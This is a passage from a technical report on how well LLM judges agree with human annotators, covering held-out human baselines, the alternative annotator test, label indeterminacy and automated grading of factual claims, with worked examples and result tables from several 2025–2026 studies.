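He and colleagues used the median as the pooled label and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores as the measure of agreement. With $h_{ij}$ for person $j$'s rating of item $i$, and $\tilde{h}_{i,-j}$ for the median of everyone else's, the baseline is

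$$\alpha_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\big(\{(\tilde{h}_{i,-j},\, h_{ij})\}\big)$$

over all items and all people. The table gives their results for five of the nine combinations of criterion and programming language.

| Criterion | People with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out person with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message explains why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit message describes what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
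| Code is readable | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Summary is adequate (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summary is adequate (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

In the first and third rows, the judge seems to beat people, but it falls behind them in the last column, where people are compared with the same kind of target as the judge. Neither shortfall is statistically significant on its own, so the safe conclusion is that the judge's lead disappears. The judge was clearly behind on the other three criteria.

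The held-out baseline works poorly with three annotators, because removing one leaves two, and the median of two ratings is just their average. He et al. set the minimum at four annotators.

Researchers can also skip pooling and treat the judge as one more rater, which works with small panels. They compare the average agreement between pairs of people with the average agreement between the judge and each person. On all nine combinations, people agreed with one another more than with the judge. The difference in alpha ranged from 0.04 for explaining why a change was made to 0.31 for the fluency of Java summaries, and the confidence interval included zero only for readability. The factuality check at the start of this section also compared individual raters, so pooling can't explain its result.

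### Contested items

An overall agreement figure mixes clear items with disputed ones. According to He and colleagues, Elangovan and colleagues showed in 2025 that, on disputed items, a judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommended grouping items by how much the annotators agreed and reporting the judge's agreement for each group.

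The groups of items on which people disagree can be large. When six people rated how well commit messages described what changed, they all gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the messages, and their ratings were at least two points apart on 45%. But grouping items by disagreement can distort the comparison with a judge. If a researcher selects only the items on which two annotators gave different yes/no labels, the annotators agree on 0% of them by definition. Someone flipping a coin would match each annotator about half the time, and so would appear to agree with the annotators more than the annotators agree with each other.

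The code summaries showed a similar pattern. Where all three people gave different scores for adequacy, their agreement was close to zero, while GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The held-out baseline didn't remove this lead, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a person as the judge. They set that person's ratings aside and used the other two people's ratings to decide which summaries were contested. The person's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4 Turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

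With six annotators, researchers can use half of the panel to choose the contested items and the other half to measure agreement. For the messages whose ratings for explaining why were most disputed, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while agreement among people was 0.40. This lead of 0.24 (calculated before rounding) fell to 0.06 when GPT-4 was compared with a held-out person, and to 0.03 when separate halves of the panel chose and scored the messages. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters, but that comparison used the same ratings to select the items and measure agreement.

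He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives contested items less weight. For each item, let $H_i$ be the average distance between two people's ratings, $J_i$ the average distance between the judge and a person, and $R_i$ the average distance between a person and a scorer who draws ratings at random from the overall mix. Then

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\, R_i - H_i).$$

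The score is about 0 for a judge that rates at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to people as they are to each other. If three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5, they are further apart than random ratings would be, so the item doesn't count toward the score. GPT-4 scored 0.87 when judging explanations of why something changed and 0.75 when judging descriptions of what changed. Some judges scored above 1 on readability, but people agreed on it little more than random raters would, so small differences changed the score a lot.

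### Newer judges, and what software text can settle

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three were significantly below the held-out human baseline on every criterion when all items counted. For explaining why a change was made, they reached 0.60 to 0.64, below the 0.75 of the much older GPT-4. For describing what changed, they reached 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41 but below the human 0.65.

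Two systems that combine the verdicts of several AI agents did no better overall, although both matched the human baseline on readability. None of the five newer judges beat the original study's best judge in more than four of the nine comparisons.

These results don't mean that newer models understand code less well. He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and those studies had picked them because they worked best with other models. Alpha also counts a consistent difference in harshness as disagreement, so a few rated examples in the prompt might bring a newer model's ratings closer to people's.

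Only some of the criteria resemble factual accuracy or relevance, and none of the three sets covers bias. Whether a commit message correctly describes a change is close to groundedness, with the code as the source. The conciseness of a summary overlaps with relevance because unnecessary material lowers both scores. Fluency and readability resemble neither accuracy nor relevance. The gaps may therefore differ in size for a judge of medical answers or political slant, but the problems with pooling and selection still apply because they come from the arithmetic, not the kind of text.

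### The alternative annotator test

A held-out baseline gives two numbers but no threshold for how close they must be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a yes/no decision about whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and, by the paper's estimate, 50 to 100 items.

The test holds out one annotator at a time. For each item they labelled, it calculates the share of the other annotators who chose the judge's label and the share who chose the held-out annotator's label. If the others chose yes, yes and no, a yes from the judge scores 2/3 and a no from the held-out annotator scores 1/3, so the judge wins the item. A tie counts as a win for both. For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance from the others' ratings instead.

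Let $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho_j^{\text{person}}$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the judge. The test then tries to reject the hypothesis that the judge is too far behind:

$$H_0: \rho_j^{\text{judge}} \le \rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They run a paired t-test for each annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it "wins" against at least half of the annotators, which means at least two when there are three.

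The allowance can decide the result. In an invented example with 200 items, the judge does better than a particular annotator on 20, the annotator does better on 40, and they tie on the rest. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.80 and the annotator's is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.005 and the judge wins, although the annotator did better twice as often. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge doesn't win. Using the larger allowance for experts makes economic sense because they cost more, but it makes the test most lenient when the annotators are most skilled.

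Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some way of prompting. With plain prompts, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, the set of rated summaries. A single verdict for all of SummEval would hide differences between its criteria. When the team split the set by criterion, most models passed on relevance and coherence but failed on fluency and consistency (SummEval's name for groundedness).

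On SummEval, adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average win rate from 0 to 0.77 in repeated samples of three annotators and 100 items. Asking the models to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

A judge that fails the test isn't necessarily worse than people. With few items or inconsistent annotators, the test often can't reject the hypothesis even for a good judge. The MT-Bench set had only about two annotators per item, so removing one usually left a single person to compare with.

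The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement (one minus Krippendorff's alpha) may rise by up to 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must exceed 0.56 by a statistically significant margin.

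Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 (35%) of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge used its best prompt, they passed in 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No judge passed on a dataset of hate-speech ratings.

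One of the image sets also included correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing was related to accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test is much less informative when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once alpha among annotators fell below 0.1, because the test permits a larger loss when annotators disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

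### A spread estimated from three annotators

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask a different question: whether a judge's agreement with people falls within the normal range for a person. Three trained annotators and 54 judges scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 judges reached. Han and colleagues then calculated

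$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average Cohen's kappa with the three people, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. The mean was 0.801. They call a judge "human-like" if $z$ is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is higher. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent, so half of the 54 passed.

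The weak point is $\sigma_{\text{human}}$, because three annotators form only three pairs, and one unusual annotator shifts the kappas of two of them. The 1,994 answers make each kappa more precise, but how much kappas would vary among other annotators remains unknown.

The test is easier for a judge to pass when the human kappas vary more. In a hypothetical example, if the three human kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.008, and a judge with a kappa of 0.77 fails with a $z$ of −3.7. If the human kappas are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.041, and the same judge passes with a $z$ of −0.7.

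Han and colleagues also calculate the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, whereas the usual sample estimate divides by two. Dividing by two would shrink every $z$ by about 18% and reclassify one of the four super-consistent judges as human-like. That judge's kappa was 0.804, only 0.003 above the human average.

The published scores don't quite follow the formula either. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.798, below the human average of 0.801, so its $z$ should be negative, but it is listed as +0.61. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but they define it as an average over pairs of people, so adding a judge can't change it. The kappas are easier to interpret. The 27 judges that passed had kappas between 0.753 and 0.813, so on this task they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

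Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent judges are more reliable or just ignore subtleties that divide people. Higher agreement can come from lower noise alone. In the pooling example, a judge that gave the prevailing view 90% of the time would match each annotator on 74% of items, while the annotators matched each other on 68%. Calderon and colleagues similarly prove that, with categorical labels, a judge does best on their test by always predicting the majority vote. Neither method gives a judge credit for recognising merit in the minority view.

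### When more than one label is defensible

Careful annotators can disagree about some items. For those items, it is wrong to treat the prevailing view as the right answer and disagreement as noise, as this report has done so far. For example, the pharmacy's leaflet also says "Do not take more than three tablets in 24 hours". If the chatbot includes this in its answer about taking ibuprofen on an empty stomach, one annotator might call it irrelevant because the customer didn't ask about dose, while another might call it relevant because anyone about to take the tablets should know it.

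*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items like this one, where a rater could reasonably choose more than one label. Most annotation tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick exactly one. Guerdan and colleagues instead use "response sets", in which the rater marks every label that seems reasonable. A rater could then mark the dose sentence as both relevant and irrelevant.

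Forced choice can favour the wrong judge if people and judges settle doubtful cases differently. For instance, people might pass a doubtful answer, while a judge follows an instruction to fail it. The following example uses 100 invented answers and two judges.

| Answers | Labels people find reasonable | People's forced choice | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant for 50, irrelevant for 10 |
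| 20 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| 20 | Either | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |

Judge A matches the forced choices on 80 of 100 answers and Judge B on 90, so a developer using these scores would choose B. But all of A's labels are reasonable, while B labels ten answers irrelevant that everyone considers relevant. When scored with response sets, A gets 100% and B gets 90%.

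Adding more annotators wouldn't fix this, because they would also give doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt. A held-out human baseline wouldn't fix it either, because the held-out person shares that habit. The baseline would be high, and Judge A would look worse than people.

Guerdan and colleagues compared selecting judges with forced-choice labels and with response sets, on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse. Forced choice is less likely to lead to a poor selection when a task has few doubtful items.

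Almost any judge will score well against response sets if annotators mark both labels on most items. Similarly, a judge that labels at random can pass the test by Omar and colleagues when people hardly agree. A developer would need to report how often annotators marked more than one label, along with the judge's score.

Disagreement can also come from lasting differences between groups, such as political and social identity. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct labels. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. They suggest running the test separately for each group if the judge is meant to represent all of them. A stricter version, for cases where the groups are unknown, also fails a judge that makes the panel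 agree too much.

### Would clearer guidelines remove the disagreement?

One could object that much of this disagreement comes from poor instructions. If the guidelines stated that safety information always counts as relevant, both annotators would accept the dose sentence and response sets would be unnecessary. Calderon and colleagues list unclear guidelines and untrained annotators among the causes of high disagreement. They see it as an advantage that a judge can fail their test for this reason, because the failure can alert researchers to a problem with the annotation.

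Careful preparation seems to help with factual accuracy. Han and colleagues trained their annotators on model examples and required 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before the main work began. The resulting kappa of 0.801 is high, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. The annotators also had reference answers, so they could settle many questions that a judge of relevance or bias would have to leave open.

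Guerdan and colleagues reply that clearer definitions reduce the problem but often can't remove it. The code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* lists factuality, toxicity and relevance as tasks where several labels can be valid, for instance because the rater lacks cultural context. Guidelines also can't supply context missing from the item. For example, an annotator who sees only the question about ibuprofen can't know whether the customer has already read the dose on the packet.

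A guideline can still produce agreement in such cases by requiring annotators to label doubtful sentences irrelevant. Kappa would rise, but the "irrelevant" label would include some sentences that a customer might find useful. The rule may suit a pharmacy that wants short answers but not one that wants every warning repeated. The judge's prompt needs the same rule as the guideline.

Response sets, which record every label an annotator considers reasonable, can help to show whether annotators disagree because an item is ambiguous or for another reason. If one annotator marks only "relevant" and another marks only "irrelevant", at least one has misread the item or the guidelines, or they hold different standards. A discussion or a clearer rule may settle the disagreement. If both annotators mark both labels but chose differently when forced to pick one, the item is ambiguous, and the judge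 can give either label without being wrong.

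## Grading factual accuracy

People rarely disagree about factual accuracy when the answer is a name, a date or a number. In *SAGE* (2025), a study of judges that search the web, human annotators graded 300 short answers from each of three models on each of two question sets. They agreed on 97% to 98.3% of the answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.95. Agreement is much lower for a biography of several hundred words, because the grader has to identify the separate claims and find evidence for each one.

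### Short answers with a reference

When the answer is short and there is a reference, the judge only has to decide whether the two match. To keep that decision simple, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, limited FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions from Google, to questions with one stable answer that Wikipedia confirms. Some references state a tolerance, such as accepting anything from 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of triphosgene. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times, labelling it correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown, and the score is the average. The "unknown" label, for cases where the judge can't tell whether the answer matches the reference, made the grading more accurate.

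Judges differ more when the answers are full sentences. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) applied five published training methods to the same small Llama model and compared the resulting models with the original. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and a second judge, gpt-oss-120b, regraded them. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, the second judge changed up to a third of the labels.

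No model's accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by more than 6.3 percentage points between the two judges, so most of the changes in grades either cancelled out or were between "incorrect" and "not attempted". The two worst models were the same under both judges. But a developer looking for wrong answers would have received quite different lists from them.

### From a long answer to a score

Long answers seldom have a reference that covers everything in them, so most automated graders work in steps. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used systems. FActScore (2023) splits a response into "atomic facts", which are single pieces of information, and checks them against a Wikipedia page. SAFE (2024) also rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant facts, and by default runs five Google searches for each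 remaining fact before judging it. Amatya and colleagues used a third system, VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten web search results.

Splitting a response into claims gives inconsistent results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In one biography it treated bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. In another it counted "was a community leader" twice because one copy had a typo. Human checks usually miss such problems because annotators label claims that the system has already extracted. They can mark a song title as not a claim, but they never see a false statement that the system failed to extract.

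Next, each claim must be understandable on its own. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", taken from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. An annotator can identify the film from the previous sentence, but a judge that receives only the claim lacks that context. If the claim is rewritten to name the film and the wrong title is inserted, the judge may give a correct verdict on a claim that isn't in the biography.

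Existing annotated sets contain many statements that are hard to check without their context. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model read each one without its source. The model classed about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

The choice of evidence can matter more than how well the judge reads it. FActScore rejects the claim about Hackford because it is missing from Flaherty's Wikipedia page, although the film's own page confirms it. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access label 786 facts from biographies (Fleiss' kappa 0.77), then compared three systems, including their own, BAFE, with the majority label.

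| System | Evidence | Agreement with majority label |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.5% |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page doesn't support the fact | 89.3% |

More searching did not always help. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches often returned duplicates and that short extracts from web pages could mislead the judge because they lacked context.

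Amatya and colleagues isolated the effect of evidence by keeping the judge and the claims fixed and replacing the web results with passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. The original model's precision on biographies (the share of claims the judge marks as supported, averaged over responses) fell from 35% to 14%. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. VeriScore gives the same label to false claims and to true claims without evidence, so the lower score doesn't mean the biographies contained more errors than the web check had suggested.

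Two of the trained models also moved from below the original model to above it in the ranking. By comparison, no training method raised precision on biographies by more than 2.3 points when the judge used web evidence.

After the verdicts, the system adds up the score. With $T$ claims, of which the judge marks $S$ as supported, Amatya and colleagues use

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

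$P$ is precision, and $R_K$ rises with the number of supported facts in a response, up to $K$, so that a model can't get a high score by stating one safe fact. A wrong verdict affects both. Suppose a response makes 30 claims, 15 of them supported, and $K$ is 20. Its score should be 0.60, but if the judge wrongly rejects three of the supported claims, the score falls to 0.48.

The score can also change while the verdicts stay the same. $K$ is usually the median number of claims per response across the models in the comparison, so adding a model can change the score of every other model. For the original model's biographies, raising $K$ from 5 to 29 lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.33. Responses without claims are another problem. One training method had taught the model to give one-word answers, which often contained no claim. The model's precision on general instructions was 10% when answers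 without claims counted as zero, and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

### An audit of 300 claims

To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the paper's authors separately labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim, they read the surrounding sentences and up to ten web results, and had to ignore their own knowledge. The audit therefore tests how the judge assesses evidence, not whether its search found the right pages. Claims that the evidence didn't settle counted as unsupported. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

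| Comparison (is the claim supported?) | Claims | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore with first annotator | 261 | 79.7% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore with second annotator | 289 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| First annotator with second | 261 | 77.8% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore with the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84.2% | 0.65 |

The 84.2% in the last two rows is VeriScore's agreement with people on only the 203 consensus claims, which are the ones the annotators labeled the same way. It leaves out the other 58, which were presumably harder. The annotators' own agreement on the 203 claims is 100% by definition, so comparing the 84.2% with their 77.8% on all the claims doesn't show that VeriScore agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

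The annotators disagreed on 58 of the 261 claims. Because the labels were yes/no, VeriScore matched exactly one annotator on each of these. It matched both on 171 of the 203 consensus claims. Its average agreement with an annotator over all 261 claims is therefore (171 + 58/2) / 261, or 76.6%, slightly below the 77.8% between the annotators. As in the 2026 factuality check in the previous section, the judge did about as well as a second person.

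The consensus claims still show which mistakes the judge makes. The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. (Unlike sensitivity and specificity, these are shares of the judge's labels.) VeriScore's errors therefore mostly make models look less accurate than they are. If these rates held for all claims and the judge accepted 40 out of 100, about 60 would be supported: 39 of the 40 it accepted and 21 of the 60 it rejected. These errors would not change a ranking of models if the wrong rejections were spread evenly among them, but 50 claims per model are too few to tell whether they are.

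True claims count toward precision even when they are irrelevant to the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The training reward for factual claims was 0.93 for this response, out of a maximum of 1. About two-fifths of the long biographies contained at least one irrelevant claim of this kind.

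Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and removed the irrelevant ones from the count of supported claims. Precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. The two annotators also checked these labels, and their consensus matched the model's label on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed. The model was stricter than the annotators even though their guidelines told them to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so the real drop in precision is probably smaller. When the calculation is repeated with the contested claims, the model's average agreement with an annotator is about 80%, compared with 84% between the annotators, so the model did slightly worse here than a second person.

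### "Contradicted" or "not mentioned"

When a claim fails, graders often disagree about why. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing a YouTube video. Three judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) read the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They marked each claim as supported or gave one of six reasons for rejecting it. "Contradicted" meant that the claim explicitly conflicted with the text, and "unverifiable" meant that it added a specific detail, such as a number or a name, that was not in the text.

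The two definitions overlap. For example, one claim put a subtype of autism at about 14% of cases, a figure that does not appear in the transcript and conflicts with the 19% given there. Grok labeled the claim unverifiable, GPT-5.2 labeled it overstated, and Gemini answered "unsupported", which was not one of the specific labels available. None of them chose "contradicted", the label that fits best.

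Another claim was that Western countries had accused Turkmenistan of authoritarianism, but the video said this about Tajikistan. Gemini and Grok labeled the claim contradicted, and GPT-5.2 labeled it unverifiable. GPT-5.2's label is better supported, since accusing Tajikistan doesn't rule out accusing Turkmenistan too.

A claim about something a source doesn't mention contradicts the source only if the source is complete. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a computed summary of a neighbourhood and asked three questions about it, the last of which contained a false premise. For a site in Chicago, the summary counted 119 shops and other places within walking distance, none of them a supermarket, and the false premise was that the area had easy access to supermarkets. A model that accepts this premise contradicts the summary if the list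 of places is complete, but only adds outside information if the list might have gaps.

A human annotator and an automated judge, Claude Fable 5.1, both labelled 2,203 claims from the models' answers. In 44 cases where a model had accepted a false premise, the annotator marked the claim as a misreading of the summary, while the judge marked it as a hallucination from outside the summary.

A yes/no groundedness score doesn't record such disputes, because both labels are rejections. Perez used four labels, which marked each claim as correct or incorrect and as drawn from the summary or from outside it. The judge and the annotator agreed on 85.0% of claims, with a kappa of 0.685. Merging the labels into "acceptable" and "error" removed about 145 of the 330 disagreements, which raised agreement to 91.6% and kappa to 0.74.

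The distinction matters more for a score meant to measure truth, since a claim that the source doesn't mention may still be true. The claim may even appear in a part of the source that the judge wasn't given. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash access to the videos for about 1,000 claims, half of them supported and half unsupported, and it accepted 62.6% of the claims. Some of the details missing from the transcripts had apparently been shown on screen.

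### "Overstated" or "supported"

Disagreement over exaggeration changes yes/no scores. Gemini and Grok rejected 3.7% to 6.5% of the YouTube claims, depending on the subject area, while GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 gave "overstated" as the reason for 60% to 66% of its rejections. For the other two judges, the most common reason was "unverifiable".

A video about an inherited nail disorder explained that the changes become less *frequent* from the thumb to the other fingers, but the claim being graded was that they become less *severe*. Gemini rated the claim overstated, GPT-5.2 unverifiable, and Grok supported. The prompt left some room for disagreement. Judges had to accept a claim that accurately summarises a specific point in the video but reject one that drops a caveat or turns "might" into "is", and a loose summary can fit both descriptions.

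The human labels don't show which judge is right. Two annotators labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each. The judges agreed with the first annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with the second on 90% to 95%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which suggests that it was too strict by that person's standard. But each sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected. GPT-5.2 rejected roughly one in ten of the claims that Gemini accepted, so if the accepted half of a sample was typical, the two judges disagreed on only about five of its 50 claims. Whether the search system's fault rate is nearer 5% or 15% depends on which judge is right about such claims, and the samples contain too few of them to tell.

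Perez found a related disagreement about inferred statements. For example, the statement that convenience stores offer little fresh produce is not in the Chicago summary, though a reader might infer it from the types of shop listed. In 88 cases, the annotator labelled such statements as grounded while the judge labelled them as outside knowledge. Both labels were acceptable, so the merged score did not show this disagreement either.

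A third pattern of disagreement remained in 51 cases, where a model drew a conclusion from its own earlier mistake. The annotator rejected the conclusion because its basis was false, and the judge accepted it because it was reasonable on its own. This is a side effect of splitting an answer into claims, which can easily lose the link between premise and conclusion. Perez used only one annotator, so it is unknown how often two people would have disagreed on these cases.

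Worked examples may settle such boundaries better than longer definitions. When Seo and colleagues added nine examples to their judges' prompts, nearly all the judges improved. OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on macro F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance on the "supported" and "unsupported" labels.

### Whole answers and the FACTS judges

Checking whether a response is grounded in a supplied document requires no search step, because the judge and the annotator read the same text. In FACTS Grounding, people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly, word pieces). The judge gives one verdict on each response, and a response with any ungrounded claim fails.

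When one rejected claim is enough to fail a whole response, a judge's small errors add up. Suppose a response contains 30 claims, all grounded, and a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If the errors are independent, the response will fail about 45% of the time. A person who skims a response may make the opposite mistake and miss an ungrounded claim.

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for the second version of FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had rated. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which had the best macro F1. The published figures imply that people accepted 252 responses and rejected 68, and one can calculate specificity from these counts.

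| Judge | Percent agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 75.9% | 83.3% | 48.5% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (current) | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.6% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 80.9% | 98.8% | 14.7% | 56.9 |
| Accepts everything (hypothetical) | 78.8% | 100% | 0% | 44.1 |

The two current judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agree with people less often than a judge that accepted every response would. Cheng and colleagues were still right to prefer them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. But Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is only 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5. We can't tell how bad that is without knowing how often two people agree on these responses.

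Errors can also cancel in a total. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 76.6% of the responses, close to the 78.8% that people accepted, even though it wrongly accepted 35 responses, half of the ungrounded ones, and wrongly rejected 42. GPT-5 accepted only 64.1%. The benchmark averages the two judges' results, which on this set would give 70.3%, about eight points below the human rate.

FACTS has three other parts, and Cheng and colleagues validated their judges differently:

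- **Multimodal**, with questions about images. The judge checks whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything. Compared with human labels, its macro F1 was 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions. People confirmed 63% of the contradictions it found. The judge can be very strict: it failed an otherwise good description of a mural for calling the artist's signature white instead of black.
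- **Parametric**, the short factual questions. Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with a panel of three models and found that both ranked the tested models in the same order. They give no figure for agreement with human graders.
- **Search**, with questions that require looking things up. Three people verified each reference answer, but again there is no figure for how well the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agrees with people.

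Parametric and Search use short answers with a reference, which are the easiest to grade, so the gap matters less for them than it would for long answers.

### When the annotator is wrong

When a judge and an annotator disagree about a fact, researchers can sometimes find out which was right. Often the annotator had less evidence. FActScore's original annotators could use only preset Wikipedia pages, so they had to mark a true fact as unsupported if it was missing from the page. A judge that found the fact elsewhere on the web would then appear to be wrong.

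Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels systematically. After removing the fragments, they had 1,749 statements, each with a source document and a human label. Four large language models checked every statement, and at least one disagreed with the label on about 40% of the statements. Three judges then examined the models' reasoning and kept only the disagreements where the reasoning looked complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 statements, which team members reviewed in pairs.

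Of 344 cases in which the model disagreed with the label, the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the source mentioned "United" and the statement mentioned "Red Devils". A reader who knows that "Red Devils" is Manchester United's nickname would call the statement supported, but another reader might not. Numbers also caused difficulty, for instance when a source had 1000.3 and the statement had 1000.

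Excluding ambiguous cases, the models were right in 63% of these disputes. This doesn't show that a judge is usually right when it disagrees with a person, because the filter had discarded about half of the disagreements as badly argued. The reviewers also read the models' reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall figure, 16% of statements mislabelled or ambiguous, to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data first.

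Correcting the labels changed the judges' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth, while o1 rose from third to second. The correction method may explain part of this change. It could find a wrong label only if at least one of the four large models disagreed with it, so mistakes that those models shared with the annotators stayed in the set. Seo and colleagues excluded the four from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may make the same mistakes.

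The same selection explains why o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous statements while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Every statement was included because a large model had rejected its label, so other large models were likely to reject it too.

Annotators also make more mistakes when they don't have enough time to check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, checking a statement took about four minutes. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked about 8,800 actions and claims from AI research agents, at 10 to 20 seconds each. Their final agreement was 1.0 because they discussed every difference until they agreed, so it doesn't measure how often they agreed independently.

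*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured experts' accuracy directly. PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions they had proposed themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Four in five of these tests contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect, and the rest were narrow claims that the cited source confirmed. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the tests correctly, so even if they got every sound claim right, they must have mislabelled almost half of the planted errors.

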